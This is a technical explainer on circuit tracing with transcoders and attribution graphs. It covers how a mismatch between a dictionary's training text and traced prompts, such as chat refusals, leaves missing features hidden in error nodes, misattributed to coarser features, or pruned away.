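# Mismatch between transcoder training data and traced prompts in circuit analysis

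## Transcoders, attribution graphs and error nodes

Circuit tracing is a mechanistic interpretability method that explains why a language model produced a particular output on a particular prompt by studying the model's internal computations. It replaces part of the model with a transcoder, which approximates that part's computation using a large set of learned features, only a few of them active at a time. This makes the computation easier to interpret. The method then draws a graph of how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the output. Researchers train the transcoder in advance, usually on generic web text, but the prompts they later want to explain can be quite different, such as chats, refused requests, medical notes or sentences in a rare language. The transcoder may lack the features needed for these prompts, which makes the graph less accurate in ways that are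 not always visible.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, took up an idea that others had proposed but not explored. They trained transcoders on three models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to trace circuits in the smallest, GPT2-small. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the form of the method used today, attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers drew for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chat model. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) then released *circuit-tracer*, an open library that runs the same algorithm on public models of up to 14 billion parameters. Users of Neuronpedia, a website where people can use the tool without programming, had generated more than 7,000 graphs by the time Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reviewed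 the field for a group of five organisations.

### From neurons to features

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one, the residual stream. Every layer updates this vector twice. Attention heads first bring in information from earlier tokens. Then an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network, takes the vector at a single token, computes a new vector from it and adds the result. If $x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell}$ is the residual stream in layer $\ell$ after attention, the next layer receives

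$$x_{\text{pre}}^{\ell+1} = x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell} + \text{MLP}^{\ell}(x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell}).$$

Each component only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any point is the sum of everything written so far. That is why it makes sense to ask how much each component contributed.

Each neuron in the MLP computes a number from the input and writes to the output in proportion to that number. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to many unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to understand the layer by reading them one by one. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model has more concepts to represent than neurons and so spreads each concept across many neurons.

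Researchers still disagree about how bad the problem is. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked only at each neuron's strongest activations and found them about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features. In late layers, around half or more of feature activations came from transcoder features that nearly copy a single neuron. But weaker neuron activations mixed concepts, and neurons failed on narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the best-matching neuron and the best-matching transcoder feature, then inspected the text that activated each most. The transcoder feature fired on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases and the neuron in almost none. A learned dictionary therefore still has the advantage for rare and specific content, provided it contains the relevant feature.

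The older kind of dictionary is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It takes the model's activations at one place and reconstructs those same activations from a few active features. An SAE can show which concepts are present, but it does not show how an MLP got from one concept to another, because each SAE feature is typically a blend of a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder has the same architecture and a different target: it reads the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, so it can stand in for the computation itself. In the version of Dunefsky and colleagues, with $x$ for the MLP's input,

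$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. A row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, the feature's encoder vector, determines how strongly the feature responds to the input, and a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, its decoder vector, is what the feature writes to the output when active. Training minimises

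$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises activity, with $\lambda$ controlling the trade-off between them. Both terms are computed only on the training text. Later transcoders often replace ReLU with a function that zeroes everything below a threshold (JumpReLU) or keeps only the $k$ largest activations (TopK), but the principle is the same. Dictionaries often have at least 32 times as many features as the input has dimensions. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used 163,840 features per layer.

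Researchers label each feature by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and looking for a pattern. In a blind test on one layer of the model Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 SAE features, so changing the training target seems to do little harm to interpretability.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) extends the idea. Its features read from one layer but write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, so that the prediction for layer $\ell$ sums over all features up to that point:

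$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read from layer $\ell'$. This shortens the graphs. Models often strengthen the same concept layer after layer, and Ameisen and colleagues found that on an analogy about capital cities a set of ordinary per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT folded the chain into features at the first layer. The shorter graph has a price, since the CLT's causal structure now differs from the model's own. It also needs far more decoder parameters, which is probably why the dictionaries that Hanna and colleagues list for larger open models are per-layer ones, with CLTs available only for models of one and two billion parameters.

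### Measuring a dictionary

L0 is the average number of features active per token. A low L0 makes for readable graphs and, other things being equal, less accurate predictions. The usual measure of accuracy is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU: the squared prediction error divided by the squared error of always predicting the average output,

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert y - \bar{y} \rVert^2}.$$

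Here $y$ is the true MLP output, $\hat{y}$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the mean of $y$. An FVU of 0 is perfect, and an FVU of 1 is no better than always predicting $\bar{y}$. Shabalin and Piotrowski got an FVU above 1 on Gemma 3 4B when they kept only the most active neurons and did not correct for the rest. Anthropic's largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, with 10 million features, had an L0 of 88 and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, an L0 of 235 and an error of 21.7%.

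Another test measures how much the errors affect the model's predictions. Researchers replace the MLP with the transcoder, run the modified model on a body of text and measure how much its loss rises. The loss is higher when the model gives a lower probability to the token that actually comes next. Dunefsky and colleagues did this on 3.2 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They used the original model as the best case and a model whose MLP always returns its average output as the worst. A related measure is the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the original and modified models.

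Reconstruction accuracy and loss don't always move together. When Shabalin and Piotrowski added a trained linear correction to their pruned neurons, the KL divergence fell below that of transcoders, but the FVU stayed much higher. They concluded that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the model's behaviour. A more important concern here is that all these figures are averages over a test corpus, so the error can be small on web pages but large on a particular chat prompt.

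### The local replacement model

If researchers replace every MLP with a transcoder at once, each layer of the resulting replacement model receives input that earlier layers have slightly distorted, and the errors compound. With the largest 18-layer cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on only 50% of a varied set of pretraining-style prompts. This much disagreement makes the replacement model a poor basis for explaining what the original model did.

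Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model, which is valid for a single prompt. The construction, as Hanna and Ameisen spell it out for per-layer transcoders, amounts to this:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Store every MLP's input and output, the attention patterns (the weights with which each token draws on earlier ones) and the denominators by which the normalisation steps divide.
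2. Replace each MLP with its transcoder, which predicts $\hat{y}$ where the MLP had produced $y$.
3. At every layer and token, compute the error $e = y - \hat{y}$ and add it back to the transcoder's output as a constant.
4. Hold the attention patterns and the denominators at their stored values.

The last step makes the arithmetic tractable. With its pattern fixed, attention is just a weighted sum, and division by a fixed number is linear too. The transcoder has already bridged the MLP's nonlinearity. What remains is that each feature's value before its activation function is a plain sum of contributions from the prompt's tokens, from earlier features and from the errors. Those contributions are the edges of the attribution graph. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

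$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes from the decoder vector of $s$ to the encoder vector of $t$. For an output token, a vector that reads off that token's score takes the place of the encoder vector. The edges are exact, given the frozen quantities. Freezing has its own cost, because the graph can show what information attention moved but not why attention went to that token, and for some prompts that is the interesting part.

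Because of step 3, the local replacement model reproduces the original output exactly. The first MLP's replacement gets the same input as the original and returns $\hat{y} + (y - \hat{y}) = y$, so the next layer also gets its original input, and so on to the end. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the construction to a diffusion model that processes text and images, reports the same identity up to floating-point error. The identity holds however inaccurate $\hat{y}$ is, so agreement between the graph's output and the model's is no evidence that the dictionary suits the prompt. If the true output in some direction is 10, a good transcoder might predict 9 and leave an error of 1, while a bad one might predict 1 and leave an error of 9, but the sum is 10 in both cases. Even a transcoder that returned zero for every input would yield a graph with the right output, though the graph would have no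 feature nodes between the tokens and the output, only error nodes.

The local replacement model may not compute the output in the same way as the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by applying the same perturbations to both. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. They also point out that a CLT with no error on its training text could still have learned a different function from the model's and be badly wrong on other inputs.

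Each error $e$ becomes an error node in the graph. Like a feature, it has outgoing edges because it is a vector in the residual stream, and its effect on later features is easy to compute from their encoder vectors. It has no incoming edges because it is the remainder of a subtraction, entered as a constant, and has no encoder vector to show how earlier features and tokens produced it. Tracing it further back would require going through the neurons of the original MLP, which the transcoder was meant to avoid. Ameisen and colleagues write that error nodes "pop out of nowhere". Any path traced back to an error node stops there, and the node has no label to suggest what the error contained.

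The 2024 circuits had no error nodes. Adding them made the graphs more accurate and showed how much the transcoders left unexplained. These errors are often large. Lindsey and colleagues report that in many cases error nodes are too prevalent for researchers to trace the circuits they care about. The field's summary measures of a graph, the replacement and completeness scores, measure how much of the influence comes from features or tokens rather than from errors.

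### A refused request

When a chat model declines a harmful request, a researcher might trace the first word of the refusal to find which parts of the request triggered it. Before producing that word, the model has presumably registered that a user is asking for something, that the thing is harmful and that a refusal is due. A dictionary trained on web pages may have no feature for one or more of these steps, because web pages seldom contain an assistant turning down a user. The graph will still end in the correct word, but the missing step may sit in error nodes, where the trace breaks off. Alternatively, a roughly similar feature, such as one for warning notices, may respond to the prompt, and the graph may attribute to it a step that the model carried out in some other way. The question is how often each of these happens, and whether the researcher can tell from the graph.

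Ameisen and colleagues saw the first outcome with Haiku. They asked it for an office macro that searches files for passwords, with the letters scrambled and the capitals mixed up, and Haiku refused. Features related to refusal were active at the start of the reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. They attributed this to the prompt being far from typical ones. The garbled spelling is a more likely cause than the chat format, which probably wasn't the problem because Haiku's dictionary was trained on fine-tuning data as well as pretraining text. However, this is a single prompt, with no plainly spelled version for comparison, and Hanna and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that nobody had yet studied refusals systematically with circuits.

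## How training text decides which features a transcoder has

A transcoder starts from random weights, and training adjusts its features to lower the average loss over the tokens of the training text. A feature that would be useful on a chat prompt is therefore learned only if it also helps on that text. Researchers fix the number of features before training starts, so features for concepts that are common in the training text can displace features for concepts that are rare in it.

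### What a feature is worth during training

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, write the loss of an SAE as an expectation over the data. A transcoder's loss has the same form:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\ell(x)\right].$$

Here $x$ is the model's activation at a randomly drawn token, and $\ell(x)$ is the prediction error at that token plus the sparsity penalty. If a share $m$ of the tokens comes from chats and the rest from web pages, the expectation splits into

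$$\mathcal{L} = (1-m)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{web}} + m\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{chat}}.$$

With $m = 0$ the second term vanishes. The error on chats can then be as large as it likes without affecting training.

To see what a single feature contributes, take a concept that is present at a share $p$ of the tokens. When it is present, the MLP adds a vector of length $a$ to its output, in a direction that no other feature covers. Without a feature for the concept, the squared error on those tokens is $a^2$. With a perfect feature the error is zero, but one more feature is active, which costs $\lambda$. Nothing changes on the other tokens. The feature therefore lowers the average loss by

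$$\Delta = p\,(a^2 - \lambda).$$

This formula assumes a penalty on the number of active features. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) used a variant that steers this number towards a target for Google's open dictionaries. With the older penalty on the sum of activations, the best activation $z$ minimises $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which gives $z = a - \lambda/2$ and a gain of $p\,(a - \lambda/2)^2$. TopK dictionaries have no $\lambda$, but they allow only $k$ active features per token, so activating one feature displaces another. In all these versions the gain is proportional to $p$.

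Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, turned this into an allocation problem for a whole dictionary. If concept $i$ has frequency $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ of the $N$ available features, the loss is

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the remaining loss on concept $i$ when it is present. For concepts of size 1 that are simply on or off, one feature each is enough and gains $p_i(1-\lambda)$. The best dictionary then covers the $N$ most frequent concepts and nothing else. With concepts of different sizes the ranking goes by $p_i(a_i^2 - \lambda)$, so a rare concept with a large effect can beat a common one with a small effect.

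The model assumes that every feature serves one concept and that different concepts use orthogonal directions. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real dictionaries violate both assumptions. The model also describes the best possible dictionary, which training may not find. It still shows that, for a transcoder, a concept's frequency has to mean how often the MLP responds to it, because $a$ is the size of what the MLP writes in response to the concept. If a concept is present in the residual stream but the MLP at that layer does nothing with it, $a$ is zero and the concept gets no feature there, however common it is.

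### A worked example

The numbers here are made up for illustration. Let $a^2 = 4$ and $\lambda = 1$, so a feature lowers the loss by $3p$. Assume the last feature to get a place in the dictionary lowers the loss by 0.00001, so any feature that lowers it by less is left out.

Suppose a concept, perhaps an assistant's apology before a refusal, appears at one token in ten million on the web and one in a thousand in chats. On web text its feature would gain $3 \times 0.0000001 = 0.0000003$, about 1/33 of the cut-off. On chat text it would gain 0.003, which is 300 times the cut-off. The model's computation is the same in both cases, and the feature would be equally useful to someone tracing a chat.

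How much chat text would a mixture need? The concept's overall frequency has to reach $0.00001/3 \approx 0.0000033$, or one token in 300,000. Ignoring the few occurrences on the web, the chat share must satisfy

$$0.001\,m \ge 0.0000033, \quad\text{so}\quad m \ge 0.33\%.$$

Counting the web occurrences lowers the required share of chat text to 0.32%, which suggests that adding a small amount of the right text can matter. The calculation holds the cut-off fixed, but chats also bring many other concepts, and each one that gains a feature displaces another concept. At 0.32%, only the most common chat concepts would gain features, while at 50% the dictionary would lose much of its coverage of web text.

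Rarity also makes a feature hard to learn. The concept would occur about 40 times in 400 million web tokens, compared with 400,000 times in the same amount of chat. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) updated their transcoder once every 32,768 tokens in *Cross-Layer TopK*. At that rate, 400 million web tokens give about 12,200 updates, and at most about 40 of them would include the concept. That may be too few for a clean feature to form, even if the dictionary has a free place for it.

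### Concept frequency and dictionary size

Another option is to keep the text the same and add features. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial chat model. They found that the rarer a concept is in the training data, the more features an SAE needs before it has one for that concept. As a rule of thumb, an SAE needs on the order of a billion live features, meaning features that still fire, to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

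Even the largest of the three dictionaries, the 34-million-feature SAE, had obvious gaps. Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. They estimated that finding all of the model's features this way would take much more computation than training the model did.

The distinction between live and dead features matters because many features in large dictionaries are dead. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it did not fire once in a sample of ten million tokens. By that definition, 2% of the smallest dictionary was dead, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, which leaves roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live features. The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live features. Some of the "dead" features may just be rare. If a concept occurs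 at one token in ten million, independently from token to token, the chance that it is absent from a sample of ten million tokens is about 37%.

The training method also affects how many features are dead. Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs of equal size with different activation functions. With JumpReLU, 41.2% of the features were dead, compared with about 3% with the TopK variants.

The rule of thumb fits the allocation model. If concept frequencies are roughly inversely proportional to rank, as word frequencies are, halving the cut-off frequency takes about twice as many live features. By Anthropic's rule, the worked example's cut-off of one in 300,000 corresponds to some 300,000 live features. That is fairly realistic, since the widest transcoders in Gemma Scope 2 have about 256,000 features per layer, though the rule comes from SAEs on a single layer of one model and might not carry over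 exactly. Capturing a concept with a frequency of one in ten million just by making the transcoder larger would take around 30 times as many live features. Adding a third of a percent of chat text would also be enough to capture this one concept.

Michaud and colleagues describe one way that extra features could fail to help. Some concepts take a continuous range of values, such as positions on a circle, and an SAE can keep lowering its loss by covering the circle with ever narrower features. Suppose that the frequency of concepts falls with their rank $i$ as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a continuous concept falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it receives $n$ features. If $\beta < \alpha$, common continuous concepts take up most of the features added to the dictionary. In a simulation with a single such concept, a dictionary with room for 100 million features learned only 3 million distinct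 ones. The researchers could not tell whether real dictionaries behave like this, since nobody knows the true values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Their toy experiments gave some reason for optimism, because the SAE stopped adding features early when the points also varied in their distance from the centre.

### Dictionaries trained on different text

If training text determines which features a dictionary has, two dictionaries trained on different text should have different features even when everything else is the same. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* tests this on GPT2-small by training SAEs of 12,288 features on the residual stream of one layer, changing the text or the random seed, and comparing their decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if its cosine similarity to the closest feature in the other dictionary exceeded a set threshold.

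| Difference between the two dictionaries | Shared features |
|---|---|
| Random seed only, OpenWebText | 55% |
| Random seed only, TinyStories | 56% |
| The Pile and RedPajama | 29% |
| OpenWebText and RedPajama | 24% |
| OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15% |
| TinyStories and the Pile | 11% |
| TinyStories and RedPajama | 6% |

TinyStories is a synthetic collection of simple children's stories, and the other three corpora consist largely or partly of web text. Changing the text reduced the overlap more than changing the seed, and in this study more than changing the sparsity or the activation function. The least similar texts gave the lowest overlap. The overlap between OpenWebText and RedPajama was only 24%, so generic web text also varies between corpora.

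These percentages overstate how many concepts are missing, because two dictionaries can divide the same content into different features. Even on identical text, about 45% of features had no counterpart under a new seed, so a good part of how any dictionary divides content is arbitrary. The experiment used only one small model, and the matching let several features share a counterpart, which makes the overlap somewhat higher than one-to-one matching would. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* notes that an earlier study found an overlap of only about 30% between seeds.

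How often a feature fires seems to affect this arbitrariness too. *Position* (2025) reports a similarity of about 0.80 between runs of TopK SAEs on language-model activations, where 1 would be identical, and finds that a feature's consistency depends on how often it fires. For transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared two seeds at one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Of about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a strong match in the other run, and 7,600 of those nearly copied a single neuron. With a million features, only 22,000 had a strong match. On average, features that copy neurons fire more than ten times as often as the rest. Common features are therefore fairly reproducible, but chance may partly determine whether a given dictionary has a feature for a rare concept.

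### Four ways a feature can fail

A dictionary can fail on unfamiliar text for four reasons. The right fix depends on the reason, because adding features helps only when a suitable feature is missing.

In the simplest case, the transcoder has no feature for a concept the model uses, like the missing London boroughs. No decoder vector covers the concept's direction, so everything the MLP writes in response to the concept goes into the error.

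Perhaps more often, the dictionary has only a coarser feature, such as one for warnings in general but none for an assistant's warning to a user. The coarse feature makes the specific one harder to learn because it already removes part of the error. In the worked example, suppose the coarse feature accounts for 2.5 of the squared size of 4, leaving 1.5. A specific feature that fires alongside it removes this remainder but adds another penalty of $\lambda$, so it gains $0.5p$ instead of $3p$. If the specific feature can replace the coarse one on those tokens, it gains $1.5p$. To be learned, the concept then has to be between two and six times as frequent as one that no coarse feature covers.

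Larger dictionaries contain more of these finer features. On OpenWebText, 89% of the features in a 3,072-feature SAE had a counterpart in a 12,288-feature SAE, while about three quarters of the larger SAE's features had no counterpart in the smaller one. McDougall and colleagues list it as an open problem to measure how much a dictionary misses in this way and how much that matters.

A feature can also exist but give the wrong value because training calibrated it to other text. The learned threshold of a JumpReLU feature has to separate real occurrences of the concept from interference by similar directions. If the concept is very rare in the training text, most weak signals are interference, so a high threshold makes sense. In chats, where the concept is common, the same threshold may suppress many real occurrences. TopK has a related problem because it allows only $k$ active features per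 token. When a token carries unusually many concepts, the weaker features drop out even though the dictionary contains them.

Zhuo and colleagues measured a calibration error of this kind without changing the text. BatchTopK, one of the methods they compared, keeps the largest activations across a training batch. There is no such batch at inference, so each feature gets a fixed threshold, the average of its smallest surviving activation over many training batches. Batches in which a feature never fires are left out of the average, which raises the threshold, especially for rare features. Between training and inference, the average number of active features per token fell from 360 to 289, and the FVU rose from 26.98% to 29.04%. Because thresholds for rare features are already too high on familiar text, they are unlikely to suit a prompt that contains many rare features.

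Finally, the concept may be familiar but the token may have an unusual norm, with an activation vector much longer or shorter than most. Some tokens, especially the first in a sequence, have extremely long vectors. The squared error grows with the square of the length, so at the same relative error a token 20 times longer than average contributes 400 times as much to the loss. Zhuo and colleagues discarded all tokens whose norm exceeded 20 times the batch average, both in training and in evaluation, and found that nearly all of these were first tokens. This makes training more stable, but it also means the dictionary is never trained on such tokens. A large error on one of them is therefore weak evidence about whether the concepts in the prompt have features. Fixed rescaling does not solve the problem. McDougall and colleagues divide all activations at a given place in the model by the same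 number, which sets the average length but does not change the tokens' relative lengths. The Qwen3 transcoders of Hanna and Ameisen take the MLP's input after a normalisation step, so unusual norms should be a problem mainly in the output.

### Why a transcoder can fail on familiar concepts

An SAE has to learn to reconstruct its input, which is the same function on all text. If it has good features for two concepts, it can usually reconstruct a vector that contains both, even if they never occurred together in training. A transcoder has to learn to compute the MLP's output from its input. That function is nonlinear, so knowing the response to each concept separately is not enough to predict the response to both.

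A toy MLP with a single neuron shows the difference. Let $u$ and $v$ be two concepts, each either 0 or 1, and let the neuron compute

$$y = \text{ReLU}(u + v - 1).$$

It outputs 1 only when both concepts are present. Suppose $u$ represents a request for instructions and $v$ represents explosives. If the two never occur together in the training text, $y$ is always 0 there, and a transcoder that always returns 0 makes no error. On a prompt with both, that transcoder still returns 0, although the true output is 1. An SAE trained on the same inputs could have one feature for $u$ and another for $v$, and reconstruct the prompt's input without error. Finding both concepts with an SAE therefore does not guarantee that the transcoder will handle the combination.

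A feature can also fire when the neuron it predicts does not. Suppose that in the training text $u$ never occurs without $v$, though $v$ sometimes occurs alone. A feature that reads only $u$ then predicts the neuron perfectly. On a new prompt that contains $u$ without $v$, the feature fires and writes 1, where the MLP writes 0. This error is worse for the person reading a graph, because the graph shows an active feature with a plausible label for something the MLP did not do.

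Real transcoders show signs of this looseness even on familiar text. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobian of each MLP in Gemma 3 4B, the matrix of derivatives that describes how the output responds to small changes in the input, with that of its transcoder. In late layers, keeping only the MLP's most active neurons matched the true Jacobian at least as well as the full transcoder did, and most of the transcoder's agreement came from features that copy a neuron. The other features helped predict the output but didn't respond to changes as the MLP does. The comparison didn't test new text, but a function with the wrong slopes at familiar points will probably give wrong outputs as the inputs move away from those points.

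A CLT also learns relationships between layers. Its features predict the outputs of later layers from the contents of an earlier one, so they can rely on any regularity between layers that holds in the training text. If a later layer behaves differently on a new kind of prompt, features from earlier layers cannot detect the change. In the CLT of Zhuo and colleagues, the last of the 36 layers had only 0.90 active features of its own on average, and features from earlier layers supplied part of its output.

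### The text behind published transcoders

It is often hard to find out what text a dictionary was trained on. Model cards, the descriptions that accompany published weights, usually name the model and the number of features. The card for Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-transcoders*, a set of per-layer transcoders, identifies Gemma 2 2B as a base model but does not name the training text. The card for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* covers dictionaries for a chat model but omits the chat data, which the accompanying paper describes. The card for mwhanna's *qwen3-4b-transcoders*, one of the Qwen3 sets that come with *circuit-tracer*, contains only a licence line.

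Neuronpedia lists a dataset for those Qwen3 transcoders, a version of the Pile without its copyrighted parts. But on the pages for individual features, Neuronpedia labels it as the dataset for the dashboard, which shows example passages for each feature, so it may not have been used in training.

| Suite | Model | Training text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2, base | Gemma 3 base models, 270M to 27B | Text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining data | McDougall and colleagues |
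| Gemma Scope 2, instruction-tuned | Gemma 3 chat models, 270M to 27B | The same, then the models' own answers to prompts from two public chat datasets | McDougall and colleagues |
| Gemma Scope per-layer transcoders | Gemma 2 2B base | Not named on the model card | Google |
| Open CLTs | Gemma 2 2B | No public statement found | None |
| Open CLTs | Llama 3.2 1B | No public statement found | None |
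| Qwen3 per-layer transcoders | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Not named on the 4B model card; the Pile appears as dashboard text | mwhanna, Neuronpedia |
| Cross-Layer TopK CLT | Qwen3-8B-Base | Pretraining text, reasoning traces and instruction data from the Olmo 3 corpus, 5:2:1 | Zhuo and colleagues |

One eighth of the last suite's training text is instruction data, far more than the third of a percent in the worked example. But the suite is for a base model, so using it to trace the chat version of Qwen3 would replace a data shift with a model shift. By contrast, Hanna and Ameisen used the Qwen3 per-layer transcoders on instruction-tuned models, with both plain text and chat-formatted prompts, but the share of chat in those transcoders' training text is unknown. Training text described as "the pretraining distribution of Gemma 3" may include some conversations, but Google has not released that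 data, so outsiders can't count how often a concept occurs in it.

Published accuracy figures give little information about how a transcoder handles rare concepts or chat and instruction text. McDougall and colleagues evaluated Gemma Scope 2 on pretraining text except where the paper notes otherwise, so its figures for reconstruction error and added loss mostly describe that text. They computed these figures on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about 2.1 million tokens, after removing special tokens such as start and end markers. A concept that occurs once in ten million tokens would appear an average of 0.2 times in a sample of that size, so the figures would probably be the same with or without a feature for it. One comparison of attribution graphs used a chat model, Gemma 3 1B, but only on a single prompt, an unfinished sentence about a "National Data Authority". Zhuo and colleagues evaluated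 on held-out text from their own mixture and reported one average for all of it, which does not show how the dictionary performs on the instruction data alone.

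## How a missing feature shows in an attribution graph

When a transcoder has no feature for something an MLP writes, the effect still appears in the graph, because the local replacement model adds every error back in. The graph has a visible gap only where the effect comes from an error node. The effect can also come from a feature with a different meaning, or from many features that are each too weak to survive pruning.

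### An error node in place of the feature

In the earlier example of the refused request, an MLP in a middle layer writes a vector at the request's last word that marks the request as harmful. Attention carries this vector to a refusal feature at the start of the reply, where it adds 6 to the feature's value (the numbers here are made up). Other sources, such as features for the chat format, add 4, for a total of 10. With a good dictionary, the 6 appears in the graph as an edge from a harmful-request feature, which has its own incoming edges from the words that made the request harmful.

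Now suppose the transcoder lacks the harmful-request feature and no other feature responds in its place. The prediction $\hat{y}$ leaves the vector out, so the error $e = y - \hat{y}$ contains all of it. The edge of 6 comes from the error node instead, and the refusal feature's inputs still add up to 10. Everything after the missing feature looks the same, but the error node has no incoming edges, so the graph no longer connects this step to the words that caused it.

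The error node also does not show how many features are missing. Each layer has one error node per token, which combines everything the dictionary missed there with the inaccuracy of its existing features. If one missing feature adds 5 to the refusal feature and another subtracts 5, the edge from the error node to the refusal feature is zero, even though the graph leaves out two steps the model performed.

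Ameisen and colleagues describe a related problem in per-layer transcoders, which they call "chain-breaking". If a model strengthens a concept over seven layers, the dictionary needs a feature for it in each layer, and a single missing feature interrupts the trace. A CLT reduces this risk because one feature can cover the whole chain. But if that feature is missing, the concept can end up in the error at every layer the feature would have written to.

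### A coarser feature gets the credit

Suppose instead that the dictionary has a feature for warning notices, whose decoder vector points partly in the same direction as the missing feature's. It fires on the request and supplies 4 of the 6 units of input that the refusal feature previously got from the error node. The share of the refusal feature's input that comes from errors falls from 60% to 20%. The graph looks more complete, but a reader would conclude that the model recognised something like a warning notice.

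The path back to the prompt may be wrong too. The incoming edges show what activated the warning feature, which might be an imperative verb or an exclamation mark, even though the model responded to the name of an explosive. The coarse feature can also contribute too much. If it contributes 8 when the correct total is 6, the error node contributes −2, and the graph shows the wrong feature with a larger effect than the right one would have had.

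*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) gives an example of how plausible the remaining features can look when one is missing. The researchers trained two SAEs of equal size on the same chats with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One reconstructed the activation at each token, as usual, and the other reconstructed the average activation over a whole turn. They compared the two on an answer that wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged SAE had an active feature for incorrect answers to puzzles of this kind. The most active features of the per-token SAE were about digits and numerical reasoning, and none indicated that the answer was wrong. Someone with only the per-token SAE would have seen relevant features with sensible labels and no sign that anything was missing. The researchers picked this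 example by hand to illustrate the contrast, so it does not show how often this happens.

Labels make wrong credit harder to notice. If a feature responds to both warning notices and refusals, but the example passages all come from web pages, its label will mention only the notices. Ameisen and colleagues included two collections of chats among their example texts, which reduces this problem. Even so, they mislabelled features on a task as simple as addition. They thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, when it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct such mistakes by running every sum of two numbers below 100, but refusals can't be checked this way because nobody can list them all.

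The closest measurement of wrong credit comes from image classifiers. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained SAEs on the activations of classifiers for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A vision-language model labelled each feature from the 25 images that activated it most. The labels of active features tended to fit corrupted images and images of unfamiliar things less well than familiar images. Wrong credit would produce this pattern, but the classifiers hadn't been trained on such images either, so their own representations may have been at fault. A chat model, by contrast, has been trained on many chats, even if its transcoder hasn't.

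### Many weak features that pruning removes

An unfamiliar vector can also overlap slightly with the encoder vectors of many features and activate all of them weakly. If 30 features each contribute 0.2 to the refusal feature, they account for the full 6 and the error is zero, but none of them represents a harmful request.

A careful reader might notice the 30 features in the full graph, but full graphs are too large to read, so researchers prune them. Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their influence on the output, calculated over all paths from each node to the output, and keep the highest-ranked nodes that together account for about 80% of the total influence. If half of the output's input comes from the refusal feature, a single harmful-request feature would have an influence of $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$ and would easily rank high enough to be kept. Each of the 30 weak features has an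 influence of only 0.01, so pruning would probably remove them all. The refusal feature would remain, but the graph would no longer show most of its input.

Researchers often group features with similar roles into a "supernode". This helps when one concept has split into several related features, but it helps less when the features are scattered, because their labels may have nothing in common.

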